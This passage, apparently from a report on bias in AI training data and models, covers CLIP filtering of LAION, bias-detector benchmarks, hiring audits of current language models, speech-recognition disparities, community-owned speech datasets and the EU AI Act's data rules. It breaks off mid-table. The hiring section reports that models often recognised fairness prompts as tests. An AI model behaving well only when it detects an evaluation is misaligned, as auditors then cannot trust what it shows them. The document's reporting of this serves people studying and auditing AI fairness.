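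Hong and colleagues ran Amazon's face analysis software on a sample of the pictures and kept about 11,000 that had a single face. There were 42.1% more male faces than female ones before filtering, and 63.9% more after. Women over 20 passed the filter less often than men of the same age, while girls passed more often than boys. Hong and colleagues call this exclusion amplification, because the groups with fewer pictures also lost a larger share of them.

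The pattern was less simple for race. Faces that CLIP itself associated with Black people passed most often, followed by Latino, white and Asian faces. A high pass rate can also be a bad sign. Captions that mentioned Latina or Asian women passed more often than captions about men from the same groups, and the researchers suspect this is because media often sexualise these women.

The filter does this because CLIP cannot independently check whether a caption is accurate. It gives high scores to image-caption pairs that resemble its own training data, which OpenAI has never released. A caption with the word "technology" was more likely to pass if it also mentioned a man than if it mentioned a woman. Developers then train new models on the pairs that pass, so CLIP's stereotypes partly determine the new models' training data. OpenAI stated in CLIP's documentation that any deployed use was out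 of scope.

### Language models as bias detectors

A better detector might make it possible to remove hateful text without also deleting ordinary writing by or about minorities. *Evaluating LLMs for Detecting Demographic-Targeted Social Bias* (Majumdar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could serve as one. The study combined 12 existing datasets into a benchmark of 46,781 English texts and had models identify which, if any, of nine characteristics, such as gender, race or disability, each text attacked or stereotyped.

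The researchers compared large models given instructions and examples with much smaller models trained specifically for the task. The table shows results for the best model of each kind and for Llama Guard, which developers normally use to block harmful requests and answers.

| Model | Biased texts it missed | Harmless texts it flagged | Time per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, with ten examples | 4.6% | 55.7% | 0.59 seconds |
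| DeBERTa-v2-XL, trained for the task | 4.7% | 22.5% | 0.10 seconds |
| Llama Guard 3 8B, with ten examples | 35.9% | 18.6% | 0.37 seconds |

The small model was clearly better, but it would still be a poor filter for web text. About 70% of the texts in the benchmark were biased, far more than on the web. Suppose only 1% of 10,000 web passages are biased. The small model would find 95 of those 100, but it would also flag about 2,200 harmless passages, so 96% of the passages it flagged would be harmless. The real share should be lower, since many of the harmless texts in the benchmark mention minorities to make the task difficult, but harmless passages that mention minorities are also the ones a developer would least want to lose.

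The trained models also had trouble with texts that attacked people on two grounds at once. One of them, RoBERTa-large, had a miss rate up to 44 percentage points higher for texts aimed at both gender and sexual orientation than for texts aimed at only one of these. The large models in the study date from 2024, and current ones may do better. For now, such detectors look more useful for estimating how much biased text a dataset contains, or for choosing passages for a person to read, than for deleting text automatically.

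### What current models do with job applications

After the first stage of training on web data, developers train a language model further on selected examples and on ratings of its answers. Like cleaning the web data, this can change how the model treats people.

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They took 12 invented applicants for each of three tasks (hiring, lending and medical triage) and gave them names that suggest a particular race and gender. The models rated applicants from 1 to 5, accepted or rejected them, and ranked them in groups of four.

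The researchers had planned to test 36 differences between groups, and none was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. In hiring, models rated Black applicants 0.047 points higher than white applicants with the same résumé, and the shares of each group they shortlisted differed by 0.2 percentage points. The order of the list mattered about as much as race or more, with the applicant listed first gaining about a tenth of a place in the ranking.

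A model might behave well only because it recognises a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave the models four identical applications with different names, the models always ranked them equal, and 89% of the time they described the request as a test of fairness or bias. The researchers therefore also paired the names with applications of varying quality. The models then described the request that way unprompted only 2% of the time, and there was still no clear racial difference, which makes the hiring result fairly convincing. The rankings for lending and triage were less precise, so a small penalty is still possible there.

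In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models pairs of applications for about 6,000 real job postings. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured white names over Black ones by 2.1 percentage points and men over women by 1.9. Of the 13 newer models, none significantly favoured white names and nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.0 points. Most of the newer models also favoured women. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no racial or gender gap.

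Gao and colleagues think later training explains the reversal, though they did not test this. Their explanation is plausible, because web text did not start to favour Black applicants in 2024. They also point out that favouring Black applicants is no fairer than favouring white ones.

The results depend on the task. The audit of 332,000 job postings that Criado Perez cites found that openly available models recommended women less often. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five mostly older models to estimate salaries, and all five gave figures 1% to 3% higher for the male version of the same work history. Their résumés also described men with words like "decisive" and women with words like "empathetic", and this wording accounted for much of the gap. An employer can't assume that a model that shortlists fairly will also suggest fair pay.

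### LAION-5B's removal and return

Maintaining a web-scale dataset is harder than maintaining a small one, because even its creators don't know what it contains. In December 2023, Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reported that LAION-5B contained hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse. The observatory's researchers had found more than 3,000 suspected cases in all, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse*. LAION took the dataset offline.

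LAION-5B returned in August 2024 as Re-LAION-5B. LAION worked on the new version with the Stanford researchers and two child protection organisations, which keep lists of known illegal material (LAION, 2024). The Decoder's *LAION releases AI dataset Re-LAION-5B purged of links to child abuse images* reports that LAION removed 2,236 links. LAION also published a second version with stricter filtering.

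LAION handled this much better than Microsoft did the withdrawal of MS-Celeb-1M. It explained the problem, used outside experts and gave researchers a replacement. LAION now requires people who want the stricter English version on Hugging Face to share their contact details, so it should be able to warn them about later faults.

But the old copies and the models trained on them remained. Fortune (2023) reports that the Stanford researchers asked anyone who had built a training set from LAION-5B to delete it or have it cleaned, and asked websites to stop offering an older version of Stable Diffusion. Neither LAION nor Stanford could enforce these requests. The repair also had a narrow purpose, and removing 2,236 links from billions makes no difference to how often the captions connect Middle Eastern men with crime.

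LAION's datasets also change without anyone maintaining them, because websites delete pictures. Girrbach and colleagues could recover 90.7% of LAION-400M in September 2022. CommonPool, which also consists of links, has decayed more. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026), which tests whether an AI agent can write its own image filters, could recover only 8.77 million of the 12.8 million pairs in the small version, or 69%. Two teams that download the same dataset in different years therefore train on different pictures, and nobody knows whether some groups disappear faster than others. However, people can remove a photograph from future downloads by taking it off the web, which the people in IBM's dataset could not do.

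Outsiders did most of the auditing, often with little money. Birhane and colleagues needed 6.2 terabytes just to store the English part of LAION-5B, and had the resources to examine only a sample. They argue that assembling such a dataset takes less than auditing it, and want funders and regulators to provide computing power for independent auditors. LAION at least made an audit possible, whereas the companies behind many of the best-known models have kept their training data private.

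### Shared governance of web data

BigScience, a research project that Hugging Face coordinated in 2021 and 2022, tried to decide who should control language data before training a model on it. Yacine Jernite and other members proposed dividing the responsibility. Organisations in different countries would host the data under their local laws. Publishers and other rights holders would agree terms with these hosts, and developers would apply to the hosts for access. A central stewardship organisation would bring the parties together, set common rules and help settle disputes.

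BigScience's text collection, ROOTS, covers 46 human languages and followed some of these ideas. Participants chose the sources for more than half of it. The rest came from Common Crawl, and fluent speakers helped set the filters for each language. This is a sensible response to the faults in C4, because someone who speaks a language is more likely to notice when a filter is deleting ordinary conversation. But volunteers in a research project may not represent everyone who speaks their language. The full plan also needs permanent staff and money, and BigScience lasted about a year.

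Other groups have proposed treating training data as a commons, meaning a shared resource whose users and contributors help make the rules. Open Future, a European think tank, set out principles for this in 2024 and worked with the licensing organisation Creative Commons on a proposal for a shared collection of digitised books. LAION's datasets are open but are not a commons in this sense, because the people in the pictures have no say in how anyone uses them.

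A commons could make bias easier to find, since outsiders could inspect the data and complain to a known organisation, but it would not necessarily contain less bias. Books whose copyright has expired are the easiest to share legally, and many of them express the attitudes to women and race of a century ago. Contributors would also have to agree on what to filter, and a majority vote could easily produce another blocklist that removes a minority's writing.

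### What developers must disclose

Two laws now require developers to publish information about their training data. California's AB 2013 took effect in January 2026 and covers generative AI systems available to the public in the state, with a few exceptions such as systems for national security. The EU's AI Act requires companies that supply general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, to publish a summary of their training data. This duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and suppliers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission published a template for the summary in July 2025.

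| What an outsider might ask | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the data come from? | A high-level summary, including sources or owners | Names of large public datasets, and the website domains that supplied the most scraped content |
| How much is there? | A general range | A broad size band for each type of data |
| How did the developer clean it? | Whether it did so, and for what purpose | Measures to remove illegal content and respect copyright |
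| Who appears in it, and in what context? | Nothing specific | Languages and other general characteristics, but no required counts by gender or race |

C4 shows how little these disclosures would reveal about bias. Under the California law, C4's makers could have written that they removed pages with offensive words to improve text quality. The European summary would have listed Google's patent website, which Dodge and colleagues found to be the largest source. Neither document would have disclosed how much African American English the filter deleted, which the researchers discovered only by rebuilding the dataset.

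The disclosures are more useful when they name a dataset that anyone can download. If a developer lists LAION-400M, an outsider can look up Girrbach and colleagues' results or repeat their analysis. If the developer lists web pages that its own software collected, an outsider can see which sites supplied the most material but can't tell which pages the developer kept.

The AI Act requires most suppliers of general-purpose models to document how they filtered their data and any methods they used to detect bias. This documentation goes in a technical file that the EU's AI Office can request, not in the public summary. The Act's stricter rules on data quality apply to high-risk systems, such as those employers use to choose staff.

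Even a complete list of sources would not show how later training changed a model. To find out whether a model discriminates in hiring, an outsider still has to send it matched applications and compare the answers.

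## Speech datasets owned by the communities they record

Outsiders can test speech recognition more easily than hiring, because there is a right answer to check against. Researchers give the same recordings to several programs and compare each transcript with what the person said. The usual measure is the word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

N is the number of words the person said. S is the number the program replaced with other words, D is the number it left out, and I is the number it added. Suppose someone says "she left her pen at the station" and the program writes "she left her pin at station". It replaced one word and left out another, so the error rate is 2/7, or 29%.

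Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, compared speech recognition programs from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. They matched the recordings by length and the speaker's age and gender, which left 2,141 clips for each group. The average error rate was 35% for Black speakers (41% for Black men) and 19% for white speakers. The programs got more than half the words wrong in 23% of the clips of Black speakers and 1.6% of the clips of white speakers.

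### Why the programs misheard Black speakers

Speech recognisers of that period had two main parts. An acoustic model matched sounds to possible words, and a language model predicted the likely next word. Koenecke and colleagues looked for the cause in each.

The programs' vocabularies included 98% to 99% of the words that both groups used, so vocabulary was not the problem. The companies' language models were secret, so the researchers tried three public ones. On average, these predicted the Black speakers' sentences better, but they did badly on sentences without the verb "be", such as "he a pastor".

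That left the acoustic models. The researchers found 206 short phrases that Black and white speakers of the same gender and similar age had said word for word. The table gives the error rates.

| Program | Black speakers | White speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 28% | 12% |
| IBM | 21% | 10% |
| Amazon | 18% | 8% |
| Google | 17% | 11% |
| Microsoft | 13% | 7% |

Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the developers had probably trained the programs on too little speech from Black people. They inferred this without seeing the training data, but the inference is a good one. A new dataset is therefore more likely to help with speech recognition than with the hospital algorithm, where more records of Black patients would not have fixed the fault.

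Error rates were more closely related to dialect than to race. Black speakers in Rochester, New York, used relatively few features of African American English, and their median error rate was 20%, close to that of white speakers in California. The median was 38% in Princeville, a rural community in North Carolina. Some of that difference may come from the equipment, because the Princeville interviews were recorded on cassette tape.

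The study also compared Black speakers from the East with white speakers from California. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) avoided this regional mismatch by using speakers from a single region, the Pacific Northwest. Four commercial speech recognition programs, tested in 2022, averaged 20% errors for African American speakers and 15% for white speakers. Each group had only four speakers, who read word lists, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The error rates were 23% for Mexican American speakers and 21% for members of the Yakama, a Native American people. A dataset of African American English would probably do little for either group.

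### How newer systems perform

Many recent speech recognisers use a large language model to turn sound into text. These models learn mostly from standard written English, so they might widen the racial gap. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tested this with nine openly available models and Fair-Speech, a Meta dataset in which Americans of different ethnicities read the same sentences.

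The language models did not consistently widen the gap, but Black speakers still had the highest error rate of any ethnic group with all nine models. The difference from white speakers was statistically significant for eight of them.

The exception was OpenAI's Whisper-large-v3, with error rates of 10.2% for Black speakers and 9.4% for white speakers. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had a much larger gap, with error rates of 8.5% and 2.8%, but it was still more accurate for Black speakers than Whisper, which is another reason not to judge a system by the gap alone.

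These figures are far below the 35% from 2020, but they don't show how much recognisers have improved, because speech read from a prompt is easier to transcribe than an interview. Everyone in Fair-Speech also read the same text, so the test can't measure how a model handles a sentence like "he a pastor".

Progress on other accents has been uneven. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight datasets of accented English, mostly from people who speak it as a second language. The gap between standard English and the worst-served accent narrowed significantly in only two of the eight datasets. Metzger and colleagues blame the choice of benchmarks. A developer who never tests an accent won't notice when a new model gets worse at it, and only 12 of the 61 evaluations in the developers' own reports on these systems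 considered accent diversity at all.

### Project Elevate Black Voices

Heldreth (2023), in *A partnership with Howard University to improve speech technology for Black voices*, explains that many Black users change how they speak so that a device will understand them. Google's recordings of people talking to its products therefore contain little natural African American English, and privacy rules limit what Google can do with the recordings.

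One option is to use software to pick out the natural speech. *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (2023) did this with a dialect classifier, then trained a recogniser further on the selected recordings. According to the paper, the error rate on African American English fell by 7.7% and the disparity by 38.9%. Both are relative reductions, so an error rate of 20% would fall to about 18.5%. Heldreth, who works at Google, says that speech found with classifiers was not enough.

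In 2023 Google and Howard University, a historically Black university in Washington, announced a project to record new speech. The team held events in several cities, where local Black panellists discussed technology and audiences could raise privacy concerns. Afterwards, people could sign up for three weeks of recording. The Hilltop's *Howard And Google Partner To Improve Speech Recognition for Black Users* (2025) reports that the team also worked with Black churches and other historically Black colleges and universities.

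More than 530 people from 32 states took part. They answered questions such as "What are your hobbies?" for up to $599 each, and a Black-owned company transcribed the answers, according to Washingtonian's *How Howard University Is Helping Tech Understand Black Speech* (2025). If everyone earned the maximum, payments to speakers totalled roughly $320,000.

Howard University released the resulting 600 hours of speech in June 2025. By comparison, the academic collection from which Koenecke and colleagues drew their recordings of Black speakers now has about 160 hours, according to *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026).

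Howard owns the recordings, stores them on its own servers and decides who gets a licence. Google paid for the project, provided the infrastructure and received the right to use the data in its products. Researchers at HBCUs can apply to use the data for specific projects. Howard has said it will consider other applicants later and give priority to work that fits its values. In August 2025 Google was the only company with access, and The Hilltop reported that Howard was considering paid licences to raise money and add safeguards.

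Neither Howard nor Google appears to have published error rates for a Google product before and after training on these recordings. Outsiders could test Google's recogniser on other recordings of Black speakers, but they couldn't tell whether Howard's data had caused any improvement. The project has shown that a university can collect this speech and keep ownership of it, but it is still unknown whether Black users now get better transcripts.

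### Te Hiku Media and guardianship

By 2017 Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, had digitised thousands of hours of archive recordings, including interviews with native speakers, but transcribing them by hand was slow and expensive. New Zealand's Ka Hao Fund paid for a project to automate the transcription, according to The IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak*.

Te Hiku first explained the project to elders and asked them to read phrases aloud. It needed far more speech than they could supply, including recordings of children and learners, so it ran a public campaign. More than 2,500 people signed up in ten days to read over 200,000 phrases, according to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*. Unlike Howard's project, this one has a published result. *Maori Text to Speech Model Spurns Big Techs Values*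 (2026) reports that the recogniser is 92% accurate for Māori and 82% for bilingual speech.

Te Hiku shares its tools under what it calls a Kaitiakitanga licence, from the Māori word for guardianship. Mahelona (2022), in *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages*, a presentation of Te Hiku's work, gives its aims as building Māori capability and returning benefits to the community that supplied the data. The detailed terms depend on the tool:

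- Papa Reo lets other software use Te Hiku's speech technology. Its licence forbids surveillance, tracking and building collections of Māori text or speech, according to Kukutai (2024).
- Kaituhi transcribes recordings. The people who upload a recording remain its guardians and can share it within their organisation, but the Kaituhi terms forbid anyone to use the tool to build Māori datasets or language models.
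- Rongo teaches pronunciation. Te Hiku becomes the guardian of what learners record and may train its own models on it, for purposes that fit the licence and help to revive the language (the Rongo terms set this out).

Outsiders can therefore use the technology without getting the data behind it. Te Hiku Media's *Kaitiakitanga License* explains that Te Hiku refuses open release because colonisation held back Māori people's ability to develop and innovate. By simply opening up their data and tools, Māori would, in the licence's words, "further allow ourselves to be colonised digitally". The argument depends on unequal resources. Anyone may download an open dataset, but a large technology company is much better placed than a small Māori firm to turn it into a product, which it could then sell to Māori speakers.

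I find no flaw in that as a prediction about who profits, but the licence protects only what Te Hiku holds.

A company can still gather Māori speech from elsewhere, such as the public web. Te Hiku has criticised OpenAI's Whisper for this in an article that *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* lists among its resources.

### Common Voice and African Next Voices

By contrast, Mozilla's Common Voice lets developers and researchers around the world use its recordings. Volunteers record themselves, mostly reading prompts, and can state their accent, age and gender.

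This openness lets outsiders find faults. Using Common Voice, Ginjala and colleagues found that Whisper-large-v3 made more errors on Indian-accented English than a much smaller version of Whisper (19.0% against 17.6%). About half of its errors were words that nobody had said. It transcribed one speaker's "grow sea monkeys" as "go and see what happens". Nobody could run such a test on Howard's recordings without Howard's permission.

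Open data can be as unbalanced as any other data. Audits cited by Metzger and colleagues found that mainstream American English was by far the most common accent in Common Voice's English recordings.

African Next Voices falls between the two models. Maseno University in Kenya, the University of Pretoria and Data Science Nigeria lead the project, which aims to collect tens of thousands of hours of speech in up to 20 African languages. The Gates Foundation and Meta support it, according to *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), Meta's paper on a speech recogniser for more than 1,600 languages. African institutions run the collection, but the teams have released some of their work openly, so foreign companies can benefit too. It is too early to say whether local developers will benefit as much.

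### The arguments over community control

The best argument for community control is that it may produce better data. People who change how they talk to a device may speak more naturally to an organisation they trust, and local experts are more likely to transcribe them correctly. Ownership also gives a community bargaining power and lets it refuse uses such as surveillance. Community control is still unusual, and *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* (2025), a review of research, found that community consent and shared governance remain underdeveloped.

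The main drawback is fragmented access. Apple's speech recogniser had the highest error rate for Black speakers in 2020, but Apple can't train on Howard's recordings, so Black iPhone users gain nothing from them. A developer who wanted to serve 50 communities might have to negotiate 50 licences. Howard can reply that it is still writing its terms, and that it could not take the data back after an open release. It could partly solve the problem by keeping some recordings secret and testing any company's recogniser on them, as NIST does with face recognition. Apple's users would then at least learn how inaccurate its recogniser was for Black speakers.

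Community datasets are also expensive for their size. Whisper's developers used 680,000 hours of speech, more than a thousand times the 600 hours Howard collected. Howard's dataset can still help adapt or test an existing model, but its 530 speakers across 32 states average only about 17 per state.

It is also unclear who can speak for a community. Black Americans did not elect Howard to represent them, and recruiting through universities and churches probably missed some of them. Māori writers disagree about this too. Karaitiana Taiuru argues that discussions of Māori data have typically ignored traditional forms of ownership, and proposes five new licences based on Te Hiku's. The researcher Keegan has taken a narrower approach with a Māori voice model, discussing guardianship with the three tribes of its speaker, Katipa. That works for one voice but would be much harder for 2,500. Defenders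 of community control can fairly answer that Google was not elected either, and that people can pressure a local institution more easily than a foreign company.

Owning data does not make an organisation financially independent. Google paid for Howard's dataset and is its only commercial user, which could make it difficult for Howard to refuse Google's requests. Selling licences to other companies would reduce that dependence, but would also give Howard a reason to approve more licences. Keegan's voice model relies on a local company that donated a year of hosting and computing power. Open projects also depend on outside funding. Meta's money helped Common Voice add more than 170 language communities, more than doubling the total. If the money stops, Howard and Te Hiku will still own their recordings, but will need another way to pay for looking after them.

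## The EU AI Act's dataset rules and the standards being written for them

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for any dataset used to develop certain AI systems, whoever owns it, while Howard University and Te Hiku Media set terms only for the speech data they hold.

The Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is used for one of the sensitive purposes listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, credit, education and welfare. A system is also high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, such as a medical device, that needs an outside safety assessment under the laws listed in Annex I. The Act calls the company that develops a system the provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer. If a software firm sells a CV-screening tool to a supermarket chain, the firm is the provider and the chain is the deployer.

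### What Article 10 requires

Article 10 of the Act covers training, test and validation data. Developers use validation data to adjust a model and choose between versions. Davenport (2025) quotes most of the article's text in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*. Davenport, of the University of Bath, leads the working group drafting standards for Article 10.

All three kinds of data must suit the system's purpose and be "sufficiently representative". As far as possible, they must also contain everything that purpose requires and be "free of errors". They must have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the system will be used, and take account of the place and setting. A provider can combine several datasets to meet these requirements, for which the Act sets no numerical thresholds.

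Providers must also manage their data in a way that suits the system's purpose. This covers where the data came from, how people labelled and cleaned them, what they are supposed to measure, and whether there are gaps. Providers must examine the data for biases that could endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take appropriate steps against any they find. If a system does not learn from data, the rules apply only to its test data.

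If a company rebuilt Amazon's abandoned recruitment tool today for European employers, using the same mostly male résumés, the rule on representativeness might not stop it, because applicants for technical jobs may still be mostly men. The rule on setting would raise the question of whether American résumés suit German employers, but that mismatch was not the tool's main fault.

The duty to set out assumptions is more promising. The provider would have to state its assumption that people who resemble past recruits will be good at the job, and a colleague or an inspector could object. The makers of the American hospital algorithm would have had to state their assumption that spending measures medical need. The examination for bias would probably also have caught the recruitment tool's penalty for the word "women's".

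"Free of errors" is harder to apply. If prejudiced managers rejected good female applicants and the files record this accurately, the data are correct as a record of decisions but contain many errors as a record of ability. Article 10 ties the requirement to the system's intended purpose, which favours treating the data as a record of ability, since employers buy the tool to find good staff, not to imitate former managers. Regulators have good reason to adopt that reading, given the damage that wrong labels can do. But checking labels against an independent measure of ability is expensive, and a provider could argue that its clients' personnel files are the best data possible.

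### No dataset comes with the law

The Act sets requirements for providers' data but leaves providers to find the data. Recital 68 says that providers, researchers and certain others should be able to use high-quality datasets in their fields. It names European data spaces, shared arrangements for exchanging data within a sector, as the expected source of much of this access, and gives health as an example. Public authorities may also help. But a recital only explains a law's aims, so a firm that can't find good recruitment data can't require anyone to supply it.

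This favours large companies. Sony could afford to build FHIBE, but a start-up that screens CVs probably could not pay for a comparable collection of applications. The European Parliament's study of certificates suggested that public institutions make good databases available to private firms, partly for this reason.

### Why racial bias is harder to check than gender bias

To check whether its tool wrongly rejects Black applicants more often than others, a provider has to know which applicants are Black. EU data protection law forbids organisations from processing special category data, such as ethnic origin, health, religion and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Gender and age are not special category data, so the provider can compare men with women under the ordinary rules but needs an exception to compare ethnic groups.

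Article 10(5) of the original Act allowed only providers of high-risk systems to process special categories of personal data to detect and correct bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced it with a wider version, Article 4a. The regulation, part of a package meant to simplify EU rules on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

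Article 4a lets providers of high-risk systems process special category data "exceptionally", and only as far as strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must follow ordinary data protection law and also meet six conditions:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
2. The provider puts technical limits on reuse and protects the data with state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, such as replacing names with codes.
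3. Only authorised people who are bound to confidentiality can see the data, and the provider controls and documents their access.
4. The provider does not pass the data to other parties or let them see the data.
5. The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or when the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
6. The provider's records explain why it needed these data and why other data would not have worked.

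It is unclear when other data can replace real records of people's ethnicity. Vohra and Ravikiran tested hiring models without such records, using invented applicants whose names suggested different races. This kind of test mainly shows how a model reacts to a name. It can't show whether a tool rejects good Black applicants because of their postcodes or schools. A data protection authority might still conclude from such tests that real records are unnecessary, but a provider worried about the effect of postcodes or schools should have a strong case for using them.

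Davenport's working group was not writing a standard for this permission. He explains that the permission is not a requirement, and that the group had little earlier work or expertise to draw on. He also asks how anyone could standardise "strictly necessary". Companies will have to judge for themselves what the phrase covers, and a cautious legal department may decide it is safer not to collect the data.

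### What Article 4a means for shared datasets

The ban on sharing and the duty to delete make it very difficult to build a common benchmark under this permission. A trade association could not gather records of applicants' ethnicity from 20 employers and let every provider test on them. A provider that had corrected a bias could not keep the data to check the next version of its model.

The people in the National Physical Laboratory's test photographs and in Sony's FHIBE consented to take part. Anyone who wants a lasting dataset with ethnic labels in Europe will probably need consent too. The ban on access by other parties may also prevent independent auditors from seeing the data, unless they legally count as working for the provider.

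These limits exist because each test creates another list of who belongs to which ethnic group or has which illness, and somebody could steal the list or use it to discriminate. The risk grows as more organisations are allowed to keep such lists.

Article 4a nevertheless extends the permission to deployers of high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The EU's reason, given in a recital, is that deployers can also cause bias and that bias can arise in systems that are not high-risk. The recital's example is software that scores applications for public permits or licences. The EU's data protection authorities gave a joint opinion on the proposal in January 2026. The final text applies the strict necessity test and all six conditions to the newly covered organisations.

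The extension is useful in recruitment because the employer, not the software firm, usually has the applicants' records. A supermarket chain can now check its tool's results by ethnicity, if applicants have disclosed it. It could probably send the software firm anonymous totals, but it can't send the individual records.

The chain has no obligation to check for bias, because Article 4a states that the extension creates no duty to detect or correct it. Providers of high-risk systems will have such a duty under Article 10. A deployer may have a reason to avoid checking, since evidence that its tool disadvantages Black applicants could help a rejected applicant who sues. Organisations that already want to find bias are the most likely to use the permission.

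### Later deadlines, and a way around them

Article 10 does not bind anyone yet. The high-risk rules were generally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. The European Union says the delay was needed because standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 4a already applies, so providers can start looking for bias before the deadline.

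A provider that has lawfully sold at least one copy of a system before the relevant date can generally keep selling that system afterwards without meeting the new requirements, provided its design does not change significantly. A CV-screening tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale. Few companies leave software unchanged for long, but it is unclear whether retraining a model on new data would count as a significant design change. If it doesn't, a provider could keep retraining an old tool on biased data.

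### The two draft standards

The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to turn the Act's general requirements into technical detail. After they finish a standard, the Commission reviews it and can cite it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows a cited standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. Following the standard is voluntary, but this presumption gives providers a reason to do so.

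Two of the drafts deal directly with data and bias. The first, prEN 18284, covers dataset quality and governance. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI*, the draft defines ways to measure representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness, which closely match the terms of Article 10.

Davenport outlines the draft as it stood in June 2025. It had separate chapters for raw data and for annotations, which include labels, each with a part on removing bias. The separation is sensible because underrepresentation and label bias need different remedies. Another chapter covered the use of datasets, particularly keeping test data independent in meaning from the rest. Otherwise, a model can score well on a test CV that merely rewords one from its training data.

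The draft also had a chapter on maintaining datasets, including how to retire them. Such guidance was needed because people kept using MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC after they were withdrawn. But the standard is meant to help providers comply with the Act, so someone who publishes a free dataset and sells no AI system would have little reason to follow it. This part of the work was also short of contributors, and in 2025 Davenport was appealing for more input, especially on governance and the life cycle of datasets.

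The other draft, prEN 18283, deals with bias in the whole system, including bias from design choices as well as from data, according to StandICT.eu's *AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems*. That is an advantage over a standard for datasets alone, because a model's design also affects disparities. Davenport's outline included ways to reduce bias in raw data and labels, and to reduce the effects of any bias that remains.

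According to the public abstract, the bias in question includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer", judged against their own specification of the system. A provider might specify, for example, that its tool should find the applicants most like current staff, and the tool could do exactly that while discriminating against women. The Act's ban on discriminatory bias should prevail here, but the abstract's wording gives companies a large part in defining what counts as bias.

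### How far the standards had got by December 2026

The draft bias standard opened for public comment in October 2026, according to Napolitano's *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What "Fair" Means* (2026). DIN's page for the standard, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), lists an English version from that year. The dataset standard, prEN 18284, may be further behind, as its DIN page, also titled *Artificial Intelligence*, shows only a planned number and a start date in September 2024.

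The Commission cited the first standard for the AI Act in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026. It covers quality management, meaning the procedures a provider uses to make sure it complies. Public comment on it began on 30 October 2025, according to adamleonsmith's *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. ETUC reported in February 2026 that the standard had failed to win enough support in its first vote, but the Commission still cited it within a year of public comment opening. If the bias standard takes as long, the Commission would cite it in about October 2027, roughly two months before the recruitment rules apply. Providers can prepare from the draft, but some details could change.

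The Commission blames much of the delay on a shortage of technical expertise, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The newsletter adds that the Commission will now check each draft before the public sees it. That should reduce the risk of a standard failing at the end. If a finished standard is not good enough, the Commission can write its own "common specifications", though in early 2026 it had no plans to do so and was considering guidance to fill the gaps.

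International standards already cover some of the same topics. The standards bodies ISO and IEC publish the ISO/IEC 5259 series on data quality. In early 2025, CEN put three parts out for comment, covering terminology (*prEN ISO/IEC 5259-1*, 2025), requirements for managing data quality (*prEN ISO/IEC 5259-3*, 2025) and an organisation's processes for ensuring it (*prEN ISO/IEC 5259-4*, 2025). A specification on reducing bias in models that sort cases into categories or predict numbers became a European document in November 2024, according to iTeh Standards' *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024).

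ETSI, a third European standards body, has published 18 measures of data quality for AI. Markovic (2026) reports in *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI* that tests of these measures on real datasets found gender bias and privacy risks.

An international standard does not automatically satisfy European law. The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001, a standard on AI management, as a way to meet the Act's rules on quality management, because its aims and concept of risk differ from the Act's.

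### The provider chooses what counts as fair

Under the draft bias standard, a provider must identify the groups at risk, starting from the grounds of discrimination in Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which include sex, race, religion and disability. It then chooses a measure of bias for each risk, justifies the choice and decides how much error to tolerate before it runs the test. All this goes into a "bias profile" in the system's technical documentation. (This is not the same as Ceccon and colleagues' Data Bias Profile.)

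Napolitano uses an invented example to show why the choice of measure matters. A CV-screening tool receives applications from 100 people with blue shoes, 50 of them qualified, and 100 people with red shoes, 20 of them qualified. Suppose the tool recommends 40 qualified and 5 unqualified people with blue shoes, and 16 qualified and 8 unqualified people with red shoes. The table applies the four measures she describes.

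| Measure | What should be equal | Blue shoes | Red shoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share of all applicants recommended | 45% | 24% |
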